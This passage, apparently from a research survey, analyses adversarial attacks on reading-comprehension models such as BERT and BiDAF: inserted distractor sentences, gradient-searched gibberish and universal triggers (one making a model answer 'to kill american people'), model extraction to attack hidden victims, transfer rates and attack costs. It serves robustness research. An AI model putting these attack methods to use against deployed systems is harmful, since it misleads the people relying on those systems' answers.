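| At the end | 42.45 | 79.55 | 76.95 |
| At the beginning | 41.46 | 51.96 | 77.45 |
| At a random position | 40.48 | 59.03 | 76.02 |
| At the beginning, other fake answers | 41.96 | 46.85 | 77.06 |

Moving the distractor from the end of the passage to the beginning lowered the score of the model trained with AddSent by almost 28 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by another five. The model had therefore mainly learned to ignore the last sentence. When the distractor was at a random position, 77% of the model's errors were still spans from the distractor.

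Wang and Bansal predicted which positions a model would learn to discount. For each position, they added the share of training distractors at the same distance from the start of the passage to the share at the same distance from the end. Most SQuAD passages are short, so a distractor that is always the sixth sentence is usually near the end. As predicted, a model trained on such distractors scored much higher when the test distractor was at the end (77.73) than at the beginning (64.42). The gap was smaller when the training distractor was always the third sentence (75.47 against 72.79).

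The model trained with AddSentDiverse scored about the same wherever the distractor was. Another experiment suggests that it then began to use meaning, at least a little. Wang and Bansal marked each word in the passage and question that had a synonym or antonym in the other text. The marks raised F1 on AddSent by about two points, to 44.60 after ordinary training and to 78.91 after adversarial training. With adversarial training, they also raised the score on unaltered passages from 83.49 to 84.49, recovering nearly all of the accuracy lost through that training. Wang and Bansal think that ordinary SQuAD has too few misleading sentences to teach a model how to use information about antonyms.

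Nearly two thirds of this final model's errors on AddSent were on questions it also got wrong without a distractor. In a third of its errors, the model answered with a span from the distractor. Most of those distractors were malformed or had changed a name, which the new marks did not address.

### Distractors that don't follow AddSent's rules

AddSentDiverse varies where its distractors go and which answers they contain, but it still generates them using the same rules. In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) wanted training examples that didn't depend on a person's idea of what would confuse a model.

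Their program works as follows:

1. It inserts a sequence of ten adjustable embeddings between two sentences of a training passage. Each one is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of up to 200 words, mostly related to the passage and question.
2. It uses gradients to change the weights so that the model prefers a span in the inserted text and gives the correct answer less probability.
3. It replaces each mixture with the word that has the highest weight. One result was "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best burnt".
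4. It adds these examples to the training data, retrains the model, and starts again with the retrained model, up to five times. Each round uses a random 5% of the training data.

Write *d* for the chosen span in the inserted text and *a* for the correct answer. The program minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{2}\log\big(P_{\text{start}}(d)\,P_{\text{end}}(d)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\big(P_{\text{start}}(a)\,P_{\text{end}}(a)\big) + R$$

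with *λ* set to 0.5. The term *R* depends on how similar the inserted text is to the question and to the sentence containing the answer. The program randomly decides whether to reward or penalise similarity, so some of the texts look like the question and others don't.

Liu and colleagues compared their method with AddSentDiverse on five kinds of added text. One kind is a copy of the answer sentence without the answer, and another is a negated sentence with a fake answer. "Wide AddAny" is their own version of AddAny, which can also use words from the passage and a larger set of common words. These are BERT's F1 scores:

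| Added text | Ordinary training | With AddSentDiverse | With Liu and colleagues' examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| AddSent | 49.9 | 80.4 | 57.2 | 81.7 |
| AddAny | 47.8 | 84.9 | 83.5 | 85.2 |
| Wide AddAny | 52.8 | 61.2 | 70.7 | 70.0 |
| Answer sentence without the answer | 74.4 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Negated sentence | 69.9 | 73.5 | 76.9 | 79.2 |

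Each kind of training helped most against text that resembled its own examples. AddSentDiverse raised the score on AddSent by about 30 points but the last two scores by only two to four. Liu and colleagues' examples, which are never grammatical sentences, helped more with Wide AddAny but raised the AddSent score by only seven points. On every test, training on both sets worked at least about as well as training on the better one alone. If BERT had learned from either set to check whether a sentence answers the question, the gains should have been more even across the tests.

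Adding a copy of the answer sentence without the answer can make a model fail, even though the added text offers no new answer. In one example, the question asks what was missing from a theory of combustion, and the correct answer is "Air". When the program adds the rest of the answer sentence ("did not play a role in phlogiston theory" and so on) to the end of the passage, BERT switches to "buoyancy", a word from elsewhere in the passage. In AddSent's failures, by contrast, the added text almost always supplies the wrong answer.

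The AddAny sequences in these tests were probably not fitted to BERT, which scored 47.8 on them before retraining, far above the 5.9 that Nizar and Kobren got by searching against BERT itself. A retrained model that scores well on these sequences might still fail under a new search run against it.

Cao and colleagues replaced varying shares of SQuAD's training data with TASA examples. They found that a suitable share improved BERT's scores on both TASA and a different attack, AddSent, with little loss on unaltered passages. But TASA, like AddSent, puts its distractor at the end of the passage, so BERT may have learned to ignore the last sentence, as Jia and Liang's retrained model had. Testing BERT with distractors at the beginning would help show whether it did.

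### Training on questions without an answer

Training on SQuAD 2.0 is another way to teach the distinction. Crowdworkers wrote its unanswerable questions to look as if the passage answered them, so a model has to notice small differences in meaning. Because the passages contain no added sentences, a model can't learn to recognise a distractor by its position or by a name like "Jeff Dean".

At first, Tran and colleagues found that this training didn't help. The models often refused to answer, so their F1 was lower than that of models trained on the original SQuAD. But the distractor turned a correct answer into a wrong one on only 8% to 11% of questions, compared with 25% to 29% for those models.

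The researchers then removed the option to refuse and took each model's most probable span. These are the F1 scores on answerable questions with a distractor:

| Model | Trained on SQuAD | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | The same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Without refusals, training on SQuAD 2.0 improved the scores by about five to seven points. The two kinds of training gave almost identical scores on unaltered passages, so the gain is specific to passages with distractors. Part of the gain carried over to five other datasets, where the average score under attack was 42.3 instead of 39.3. HotpotQA was an exception, mainly because SpanBERT did much worse on it after training on SQuAD 2.0, even without distractors.

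These gains are far smaller than those from AddSentDiverse, but they are better evidence of more careful reading, because the models could not have learned what AddSent's sentences look like. The gains are harder to use in practice, because a system can rule out refusals only when the passage is known to contain an answer, and in that case there is less need for SQuAD 2.0.

### An error analysis from 2026

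*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, from January 2026, sorts 2,089 errors that ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, made on AddSent. It lists negation as a factor in 40.4% of them and confusion between names or other things of the same type in 29.9%, though an error can have several factors. It classifies only 20.7% of the errors as choosing an answer from the distractor, whereas Jia and Liang found 96.6%.

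Much of this difference probably comes from what each study counted. Jia and Liang left out questions that a model had already got wrong, while the 2026 analysis covers all errors. It also puts partly correct answers, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", in a category that makes up 30.6% of the total. Some of the answers it labels only as wrong phrases may also come from distractors.

The result for negation is more doubtful. AddSent's rules don't insert "not", and the analysis doesn't report how often passages contain a negation when the model answers correctly. If about 40% of those passages do too, negation is unrelated to the errors. The total is also inconsistent with the paper's other results. It fits the breakdown by question complexity, which has 3,560 examples and implies an accuracy of 41%, but the paper gives the model's exact match on AddSent as 53.99%.

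The study also tested adversarial training, on this model and on ELECTRA-base, which has 110 million parameters. The table gives exact match:

| Model | Share of AddSent examples in training | AddSent | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | None | 53.99 | 78.16 |
| ELECTRA-small | 20% | 66.57 | 62.85 |
| ELECTRA-small | 50% | 45.62 | 44.87 |
| ELECTRA-base | None | 68.90 | 85.46 |
| ELECTRA-base | 20% | 88.43 | 89.97 |

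Another training method, meant to stop models from confusing names, raised ELECTRA-base's scores to 89.89 on AddSent and 90.73 on SQuAD. The paper concludes that a large enough model can become robust without losing ordinary accuracy.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The adversarial training and test examples both come from AddSent, so a model can do well by ignoring the last sentence and the familiar fake answers, a shortcut that Jia and Liang found in 2017. Training used 1,779 AddSent examples, almost exactly half of the 3,560 in the full set, which contains several versions of many questions. Unless the split kept those versions together, the model saw some of the test questions in training.

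The training data also included 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples, the same number as in the development set used for testing. If they are the same questions, the high SQuAD scores mean little. But ELECTRA-small's SQuAD score fell by 15 points, which would be odd if it had trained on those questions. Wang and Bansal's model lost only about a point with the same share of adversarial examples.

### Whether failures on gibberish matter

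One objection to AddAny and universal triggers is that failures on gibberish are weak evidence of how models read, because a model may answer wrongly only because the input is unfamiliar.

This is a good objection to treating AddAny's scores as a measure of how well a model reads. AddCommon supports the objection because it lowered models' scores using words unrelated to the question, an effect that word matching can't explain.

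Comparisons between different kinds of gibberish are more informative, because both inputs are unfamiliar and only one feature differs. AddAny lowered models' scores far more than AddCommon did, and the main difference is that AddAny could use the question's words. Cao and colleagues, using cut-down sentences that are also hardly readable, found that shared content words help a model much more than shared names do. Both results suggest that models rely on word overlap with the question, which AddSent exploits with grammatical sentences.

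Liu and colleagues trained BERT on AddSentDiverse, whose distractors are sentences, though sometimes clumsy ones. That training shouldn't make gibberish much more familiar, yet it raised BERT's F1 on AddAny's gibberish from 47.8 to 84.9. This suggests that most of BERT's failures on AddAny had the same cause as its failures on AddSent. The same training added only about eight points on Wide AddAny, which relies less on the question's words.

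The result was different for QANet, an older model without BERT's pretraining. Training on AddSentDiverse raised its score on AddSent from 48.0 to 73.4 but barely changed its score on AddAny, which went from 54.8 to 54.3. QANet's failures on gibberish are therefore poor evidence of how it handles misleading sentences, and the same could be true of any model that hasn't been tested this way.

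## How far an attack carries over to other models

In Jia and Liang's tests, AddSent's distractors lowered other models' scores almost as much as the source model's, while AddAny's sequences lost most of their effect on other models.

### Measuring transfer

F1 scores are hard to compare directly, because models start from different scores and attacks differ in strength. A simple measure of transfer divides the victim's loss by the source model's loss on the same examples. Write *F*ₛ and *F*ᵥ for the F1 of the source and the victim on unaltered passages, and *F′*ₛ and *F′*ᵥ for their F1 on examples built against the source:

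$$T = \frac{F_v - F'_v}{F_s - F'_s}$$

If *T* is 0, the examples don't lower the victim's score, and if *T* is 1 (100%), the victim loses as many points as the source.

Jia and Liang ran AddSent and AddAny against each of their four main models, then tested each set of examples on all four. These are the F1 scores:

| Attack and source model | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
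|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 71.4 | 75.4 | 75.5 | 80.0 |
| AddSent, Match-LSTM single | 27.3 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| AddSent, Match-LSTM ensemble | 31.6 | 29.4 | 40.2 | 38.7 |
| AddSent, BiDAF single | 32.7 | 34.8 | 34.3 | 37.4 |
| AddSent, BiDAF ensemble | 32.7 | 34.2 | 38.3 | 34.2 |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM single | 7.6 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 60.9 |
| AddAny, Match-LSTM ensemble | 44.9 | 11.7 | 50.4 | 54.8 |
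| AddAny, BiDAF single | 58.4 | 60.5 | 4.8 | 46.4 |
| AddAny, BiDAF ensemble | 48.8 | 51.1 | 25.0 | 2.7 |

AddSent examples built against the single BiDAF model lowered its score from 75.5 to 34.3, a loss of 41.2 points. The same examples lowered the single Match-LSTM model's score from 71.4 to 32.7, a loss of 38.7 points, so transfer is 38.7/41.2, or 94%. AddAny examples built against BiDAF lowered its score by 70.7 points but Match-LSTM's by only 13.0, so their transfer is 18%.

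The next table gives transfer for every pair, as a percentage, with AddSent first and AddAny second:

| Source model | Match-LSTM, single | Match-LSTM, ensemble | BiDAF, single | BiDAF, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM, single | – | 95 / 33 | 80 / 29 | 93 / 30 |
| Match-LSTM, ensemble | 87 / 42 | – | 77 / 39 | 90 / 40 |
| BiDAF, single | 94 / 18 | 99 / 21 | – | 103 / 48 |
| BiDAF, ensemble | 84 / 29 | 90 / 31 | 81 / 65 | – |

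The average is 89% for AddSent and 35% for AddAny. (One figure exceeds 100% because the BiDAF ensemble started from a higher score than the single model and lost slightly more.)

AddAny is much stronger than AddSent on its source model, but AddSent is usually stronger on other models. In 11 of the 12 pairs of source and victim models, AddSent's examples left the victim with a lower score than AddAny's did. In the exception, AddAny's examples came from the BiDAF ensemble and the victim was the single BiDAF.

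### What aiming at the source model adds

AddSent's 94% transfer from BiDAF to Match-LSTM depends little on information about BiDAF, because AddSent writes its sentences without using any model and then uses BiDAF only to pick the most harmful one. AddOneSent, which picks a sentence at random and targets no model, lowered the single Match-LSTM's score by 32.4 points. Targeting BiDAF lowered it by only 6.3 points more, so about five sixths of the 38.7-point loss would have happened without a source model.

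AddOneSent can serve as a baseline for both models. Compared with that baseline, AddSent aimed at BiDAF, which chooses sentences by BiDAF's answers, lowered F1 by a further 11.4 points on BiDAF (from 45.7 to 34.3) and 6.3 points on Match-LSTM. The transfer rate for this additional drop is therefore 6.3/11.4, or 55%. Across all twelve pairs, the rate ranges from 44% to 83% and averages 60%.

A sentence that fools one model is more likely to fool another, as Jia and Liang concluded, but this accounts for a small part of AddSent's effect on other models. Most of the effect comes from a weakness that all four models share, which a person had to think of before writing AddSent's rules.

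AddAny has no equivalent baseline, which would be a string of ten words drawn from the question and a list of common words, without any search. Such a string would probably do some harm, since word overlap alone can mislead these models. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of Match-LSTM's 13.0-point loss came from the search and how much came from adding any text of this kind. In 10 of the 12 pairs, AddAny's examples did less harm to the victim than a random AddOneSent sentence.

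### Attacking a copy of the victim

To use AddAny against a model that hides its probabilities, an attacker can first train a copy of the model. Nizar and Kobren did this with BERT, using a technique called model extraction. The attacker sends the victim model many passages and questions, then trains a new model on its answers. The attacker can see the new model's probabilities, so they can run AddAny's search on it and then try the resulting adversarial examples on the victim.

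The questions don't have to make sense. For one copy, the program made each question from random words in a real Wikipedia paragraph, adding a question word at the start and a question mark at the end. A paragraph about the video game *Doom* came with the question "By 3D the became that released the cause total lexicon, the was Doom networks?", to which BERT answered "multiplayer features". For the other copy, the paragraphs were also made of random words.

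On ordinary SQuAD questions, the victim scored 89.9 F1, the copy trained on Wikipedia paragraphs scored 83.6, and the copy trained on random words scored 75.8. The last score is remarkably high for a model whose question-answering data contained no meaningful passage or question. Both copies benefited from starting with the same pretrained BERT as the victim, which an attacker in practice may not be able to identify.

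Ordinary AddAny transfers poorly from the copy to the victim, partly because it stops as soon as the copy's most likely answer shares no words with the correct one. Suppose the copy's three most likely answers to the question about the Warsaw theatre are now "land main", "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre" and "example land main". The search would stop there, with the correct answer in second place. Because the victim's probabilities differ slightly from the copy's, the victim may well still rank the correct answer first.

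AddAny-kBest continues the search until none of the copy's *k* most likely answers shares a word with the correct answer. If *S*ₖ is the set of these answers and *a* is the correct one, the search stops when

$$\max_{s \in S_k} F_1(s, a) = 0$$

With *k* = 3, the search in the example would continue, because the second answer is correct. If the search reaches its limit without meeting the condition, it returns the sequence that gives those *k* answers the lowest expected F1.

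The table gives F1 on the copy and on the victim, with transfer calculated as before:

| Copy trained on | Search | Copy | Victim | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | AddAny | 9.7 | 68.3 | 29% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | AddAny-kBest | 10.9 | 42.4 | 65% |
| Random words | AddAny | 3.7 | 76.1 | 19% |
| Random words | AddAny-kBest | 3.6 | 52.2 | 52% |

The two searches lowered the copy's performance by almost the same amount, but AddAny-kBest lowered the victim's performance far more than the other search did. Success on the source model is therefore a poor guide to transfer. With both searches, attacks transferred better from the better copy.

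Nizar and Kobren compare these results with AddSent, which lowered the victim's F1 to 53.2, and AddOneSent, which chooses a sentence without querying the victim and lowered F1 to 56.5. AddAny-kBest lowered F1 almost 11 points further than AddSent with the better copy but only one point further with the other, so its advantage depends on the quality of the copy. They ran AddSent without crowdworkers to compare only automatic methods. Some of its sentences may therefore be ungrammatical or contradict the correct answer, and the version in which people repair and filter them could do better or worse.

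Extraction worked much worse on SQuAD 2.0. The victim model's output for most of the nonsense questions was that the passage had no answer. This gave the copy little to learn from, and the copy reached only 57.9 F1. Nizar and Kobren did not attack this victim. They expect more queries to improve the copy, but the extra queries would also raise the price of the attack.

### Universal triggers on three other models

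One might expect a universal trigger to transfer better than AddAny's sequences, because it has already had to work on thousands of passages. Wallace and colleagues tested their BiDAF triggers on three other models trained on SQuAD: QANet, which has a different architecture, and two versions of BiDAF that represent words differently. One version uses ELMo, a pretrained language model whose representation of a word depends on its context, and the other builds each word's representation from its letters.

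They also built triggers by running the search on two copies of BiDAF at once, trained from different random starting values. Each cell in the table gives three success rates: for the target answer alone, the trigger built against one BiDAF, and the trigger built against two. The last row is the average across question types, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Question type | BiDAF | QANet | ELMo version | Character version |
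|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6 / 31.6 / 31.6 | 3.2 / 14.2 / 14.2 | 12.9 / 49.7 / 49.7 | 0.0 / 20.6 / 20.6 |
| Who | 13.8 / 48.3 / 34.4 | 14.5 / 21.9 / 28.9 | 1.0 / 4.2 / 7.3 | 10.4 / 15.4 / 33.5 |
| When | 28.6 / 44.0 / 39.4 | 19.2 / 20.8 / 25.1 | 26.5 / 31.4 / 24.8 | 7.7 / 18.0 / 18.4 |
| Where | 16.9 / 46.7 / 42.9 | 5.4 / 9.4 / 14.4 | 0.6 / 5.9 / 30.7 | 0.2 / 9.4 / 8.4 |
| All | 17.9 / 45.7 / 37.3 | 13.4 / 18.7 / 24.0 | 9.1 / 15.3 / 19.6 | 7.0 / 15.3 / 23.4 |

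Wallace and colleagues say that the triggers "readily transfer", though with some overfitting to BiDAF. The transfer looks weaker against the right baseline, which is again the target answer alone. On QANet, the "when" trigger succeeded on 20.8% of questions, but the bare date "january 2014" succeeded on 19.2%, so the surrounding words added almost nothing. Across all questions, the surrounding words of the one-model triggers added 28 points on BiDAF and only 5 to 8 points on the other models. The gain was about 19% of the BiDAF gain for QANet, 22% for the ELMo version and 30% for the character version, which is similar to AddAny's transfer.

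The "why" trigger is the exception. It made the ELMo version answer "to kill american people" to 49.7% of "why" questions, a higher rate than for BiDAF itself. The difference is too large to be explained by the small number of "why" questions (155).

Wallace and colleagues claim that using two source models improves transfer except on "why" questions, where the search on two models returned the same trigger as the search on one, so the results could not change. Of the nine other combinations of question type and victim, seven improved and two got worse. The character version's rate on "where" questions fell trivially, from 9.4% to 8.4%. But the ELMo version's rate on "when" questions fell from 31.4% to 24.8%, slightly below the 26.5% that the date achieves alone.

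Adding the second source model raised the overall rate by 4 to 8 points on each of the other models and lowered it by about 8 on BiDAF. However, the character version's gain comes almost entirely from "who" questions, and most of the ELMo version's gain comes from "where" questions. Because each question type has only one trigger, these large jumps may depend as much on which trigger the search happened to find as on the number of source models. Repeating the search several times with one source model and with two would separate these effects.

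Deleting words from the triggers brought larger gains. Starting from the two-model triggers, Wallace and colleagues removed words and punctuation marks one at a time. On BiDAF, every deletion lowered the success rate. On the ELMo version, some raised it:

| Question type | Full trigger | Best shortened trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 49.7 | 72.9 |
| Who | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| When | 24.8 | 42.8 |
| Where | 30.7 | 51.3 |

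Removing a semicolon, a colon and the word "known" from the "why" trigger left "why how because to kill american people". The removed tokens had helped the attack on BiDAF but hindered it on the other model, which is direct evidence that the search had fitted the trigger to details of BiDAF, its source model.

But the researchers chose the deletions by querying the ELMo version, so the second column no longer measures what an attacker could achieve without access to the victim. The paper's abstract says that triggers cause "72% of 'why' questions" to receive the chosen answer. That figure comes from the shortened trigger on the ELMo version. The rate on the source model was 31.6%.

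### Why some attacks transfer and others don't

Models trained on the same data may learn the same shortcuts. The clearest support comes from natural language inference, where Wallace and colleagues built one-word triggers against two models and tested them on a third that used ELMo. Adding "nobody" lowered the third model's accuracy from 90.9% to 0.5% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. The five best triggers for such pairs lowered accuracy by an average of 90 points on the third model and 89 points on the source models.

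The triggers transfer completely here because they exploit a pattern in the training data. In that dataset, "nobody" is the word most strongly associated with contradictions, and any model trained on it can learn this association. The SQuAD triggers depend much less on such associations and transfer much less.

For SQuAD, the evidence on how training data affects transfer is weak. The experiments by Jia and Liang and by Wallace and colleagues used only models trained on SQuAD, so they can't show how well the attacks would work on a model trained on other data. Adversarial examples also don't always carry over between models that share both training data and architecture. In the *Beat the AI* study, retrained copies of RoBERTa correctly answered some of the questions that had fooled the original.

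Architecture seems to affect transfer, though not consistently. Jia and Liang report that examples transferred slightly better between the single and ensemble versions of the same model. Under AddAny, transfer from the single BiDAF was 48% to the BiDAF ensemble, compared with 18% and 21% to the two Match-LSTM models. For Match-LSTM, the difference is only a few points, and in one case it reverses. The Match-LSTM ensemble lost more from examples built against the BiDAF ensemble than from those built against the single Match-LSTM.

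The single BiDAF may also be one of the networks in the BiDAF ensemble, in which case part of the 48% comes from the source model's own vote.

Some of the best evidence on how models take in text comes from classification, which involves no passage or answer span. In *Generating Universal Language Adversarial Examples by Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) compared 63 classifiers on a dataset of news articles and one of film reviews, using attacks that replaced words with synonyms. For each victim model, they first measured how often adversarial examples transferred from a source model that differed only in its random starting values. They then changed one other feature of the source model and measured how much the transfer rate changed.

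They used two search methods. PWWS ranks the words by importance and replaces them in that order, while the genetic method makes random changes and keeps the best results. The table gives the average change in percentage points:

| Feature of the source that differs | PWWS, news | PWWS, reviews | Genetic, news | Genetic, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input form (characters, parts of words or words) | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
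| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word embeddings | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that input form matters most, whatever the attack or dataset. The features rank in the same order in all four columns, but with the genetic method the changes are so small that no feature matters much. They suggest that the method's randomness keeps it from fitting the source model too closely. Its examples don't necessarily transfer better, since PWWS started with a higher rate.

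This ranking probably doesn't apply directly to reading comprehension. A synonym swap depends on how the model represents a single word, so changing the word representation should greatly affect whether the attack transfers. AddSent depends on a whole sentence resembling the question, and that resemblance is present in any representation. The trigger results are inconclusive, because overall success rates were similar against the character version of BiDAF, which represents words quite differently from the source model, and QANet, which has a different architecture.

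*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for altered images. The attacked systems describe pictures or answer questions about them, and each combines a vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers, with a language model. Transfer was strong between systems with closely related vision encoders and limited between those with different kinds, even though all of them shared the same language model. Because the attack changes the image, it probably exploits flaws in the vision encoder. Whether something similar holds for text passages is an open question.

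In reading comprehension, the best-supported explanation for poor transfer is that attacks fit the source model too closely. With the same copy and the same victim, AddAny-kBest's stricter stopping rule more than doubled AddAny's transfer. Using an ensemble as the source also raised AddAny's transfer to the other architecture by about 10 points in all four comparisons in Jia and Liang's table. This may be because a sequence that fools several networks at once depends less on the quirks of any one.

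AddSent gained nothing from using an ensemble as the source, and the victims' F1 scores differed by less than a point. It chooses among at most five sentences, so it has little opportunity to fit the source model. The number of versions an attack tries may therefore explain both AddSent's high transfer and AddAny's low transfer. The more versions an attack tries against one model, the more its success can depend on that model, unless something in the search prevents this.

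Yuan and colleagues searched for the ensemble of text classifiers whose adversarial examples transfer best to other models, then turned those examples into general rules for replacing words. One news article that fooled all 63 classifiers had "keep" changed to "preserve" and "President" to "Chairman". The second change alters the article's claim about Bush but not its topic. In reading comprehension, a swap like this could change the correct answer.

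### From stronger models to weaker ones

Attacks often transfer better in one direction than in the other. Questions that people wrote against RoBERTa fooled BiDAF more thoroughly than questions written against BiDAF fooled RoBERTa. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern with their classifiers. Of the examples built against BERT and its relatives, 35.7% fooled LSTMs, an older type of network, while 19.0% of those built against LSTMs fooled the BERT group.

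They suggest that the BERT models base their predictions on more of the words in a text, so changing a few words has less effect. But the BERT models also have a different architecture, extensive pretraining, and input that is split into parts of words, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these features.

*MathAttack* (2023) reports a similar asymmetry for large language models that solve mathematics word problems. Altered problems that fooled larger models also fooled smaller ones, but the reverse did not hold. The altered problems transferred more often when the gap in mathematical ability between the models was wider. Problems that fooled a model whose prompt contained worked examples also fooled the same model without those examples, but not the other way round.

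Some of this asymmetry may come from how transfer is measured. A weaker model fails more questions even when they are unaltered, so a raw failure rate makes transfer to weaker models look better. Using a ratio of losses, as *T* does, excludes the questions the victim would have failed anyway, but it requires scores on the unaltered versions.

Attack results on mathematics problems are also an imperfect guide to reading comprehension. The solver has to calculate an answer that the text doesn't contain, so an alteration can cause a calculation error without causing a misreading. The same limitation applies to *CatAttack*, another attack on models that solve mathematics problems.

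### Natural edits and later language models

Transfer to stronger models matters more in practice, because new models replace the ones researchers used to build their tests. To test this, Wu and colleagues built challenge sets from edited Wikipedia passages on which encoder models failed, then gave them to language models that had not been used in the selection.

Each set includes only questions that at least one of the 16 encoder models answered correctly with one version of the passage and wrongly with the other. This left 234 questions from SQuAD and 442 from SQuAD 2.0, 226 of which have no answer in the passage.

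The researchers counted a language model's answer as correct if it contained any of the reference answers. On SQuAD 2.0, they also accepted phrases such as "unanswerable" when the passage had no answer. All 22 language models lost accuracy on both sets. These are the percentages of correct answers for six of them, before and after the edits:

| Model | SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 → 85.9 | 80.1 → 75.1 |
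| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.3 → 81.6 | 80.5 → 74.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0 → 83.3 | 51.6 → 47.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.3 → 81.6 | 64.9 → 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 → 73.9 | 61.3 → 55.4 |
| Falcon 7B | 53.4 → 50.0 | 32.8 → 23.5 |

Flan-T5 is a different type of model that reads the passage with one network and writes its answer with a second. Four sizes of Flan-T5 lost 11% to 14% of their original F1 on the SQuAD set.

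As a baseline, the full, unselected set of edits lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on ordinary SQuAD questions by 0.9% of its original value and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.4%. On the selected questions, the same models lost 8.6% and 15.6%. Edits that cause errors in encoder models are therefore much more likely than typical edits to cause errors in language models too.

The transfer measure doesn't apply exactly, because the examples came from sixteen source models and the two groups are scored differently. As a rough comparison, DeBERTa-large, one of the best encoder models, lost 15.0 points of exact match on the SQuAD set, and GPT-4o lost 7.3 points on its more lenient score. Larger models were not reliably more robust. For example, Qwen2.5 14B lost more than Qwen2.5 7B on SQuAD but less on SQuAD 2.0.

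One of the failures closely resembles AddSent, although the distractor came from a Wikipedia editor who was only extending a list. The question is which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the University of Chicago, and the passage lists well-known graduates, including Jon Corzine, a former CEO of the bank. The editor added more graduates, including Jon Winkelreid, described as a "former COO of Goldman Sachs". GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B answered "Jon Corzine" before the edit and "Jon Winkelreid" after it.

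Invalid questions could account for every language model's loss on the 234 selected questions from SQuAD. When the researchers checked edited SQuAD 2.0 passages that had fooled an encoder model, they found that 14% were invalid. If the same share applies here, about 33 of the 234 questions are invalid. The largest fall in any language model's score was equivalent to 32 questions, and GPT-4o's was equivalent to 17.

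Invalid questions probably don't account for all of the transfer. The Corzine question is valid, and even after an edit has removed the evidence for the reference answer, a language model may still give that answer because it has memorized the fact or because the words are still in the passage. But an invalid question is likely to "fool" every model that reads carefully, which would look like good transfer. Having people answer all 234 questions from the edited passages would settle this.

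The models may also have seen SQuAD's passages and answers during training, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has partly memorized a passage has an advantage on the unedited version, so some of the drop in its score after the edit may come from losing that advantage.

Wu and colleagues also tested 13 open language models on harder datasets, using edits that had not been selected for causing encoder models to fail. On three sets of questions that people had written to defeat BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, the models lost on average 11.0%, 12.7% and 11.1% of their original scores, respectively. These losses are more than ten times those on ordinary SQuAD questions. Later models may be less confident on questions that older models answered wrongly, so that a small edit is enough to change their answers.

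On DROP, where many answers require counting or arithmetic, the average loss was 22.2%. The validity of the adversarial examples is more doubtful there, because editing one number in a passage can change the correct answer to a calculation even if the old answer still appears in the text.

The newest language models in these tests date from late 2024, so the results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would handle the same edits. In their original form, the selected questions are mostly easy for people and for GPT-4o. If a current model failed on many of the valid edited versions, that would be good evidence that the weakness persists in newer models.

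## What each method costs as the number of examples grows

An evaluator can reuse adversarial examples that transfer well, but many attacks need new examples for every model. Write *n* for the number of examples, *F* for what the evaluator pays once, and *c* for what each example costs after that. The total cost is

$$C(n) = F + c\,n$$

The average time per example is *F*/*n* + *c*, where *F* is the setup time, *n* is the number of examples, and *c* is the time each example takes after setup. This average approaches *c* as *n* grows. If setup takes 10 hours and each example takes one minute, the average is 61 minutes for 10 examples and 1.6 minutes for 1,000.

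The table lists both parts for each method. Query counts are for a typical SQuAD question, and those for TASA and QA-Attack are rough estimates from their published settings.

| Method | Paid once | Labour per example | Queries to the victim per example | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSent | About 50 rules, 26 fake answers | Five edits, a check by three people | Up to 5 | Final answers |
| AddSent's rules alone | The same | None | None | None |
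| Questions written by people | Recruiting and training writers | About 2 to 26 minutes | About 2 | Final answers |
| AddAny | A list of common words | None | Up to 5,580 | Probabilities |
| AddAny on an extracted copy | 87,599 queries, training the copy | None | None | Final answers |
| Universal triggers | One search per question type | None | None | Gradients of a source model |
| TASA | Word lists, a model that checks answerability | None | Hundreds | Probabilities |
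| QA-Attack | A second question-answering model | None | About 150 | Scores for answers |

### AddSent's labour

Once someone has written AddSent's rules, most of the cost is crowdwork. Generating examples for 1,000 questions requires up to 5,000 edits by workers, up to 15,000 judgements if all three checkers read every edited version, and at most 5,000 model queries.

Jia and Liang don't say how long this work took. If an edit takes 30 seconds and a judgement takes 10, each question needs 5 × 30 + 15 × 10 = 300 seconds, or five minutes, of labour. Crowdworkers took less than half that time to write a new question that RoBERTa got wrong, so AddSent may not save labour over writing questions from scratch.

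AddSent's approved sentences can be reused on any number of models, so testing all sixteen of Jia and Liang's models on 1,000 questions takes one round of crowdwork and at most 80,000 queries. An evaluator who only wants AddOneSent could ask for a single edit per question. At the assumed speeds, this would cut the labour to one minute per question, though more questions would have no approved sentence.

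Without crowdworkers, each extra distractor sentence costs almost nothing, but the sentences are less reliable. Having crowdworkers edit a distractor for each of the 87,599 questions in SQuAD's training set would take up to 438,000 edits, so Jia and Liang retrained BiDAF on unedited distractors.

### AddAny's upper limit

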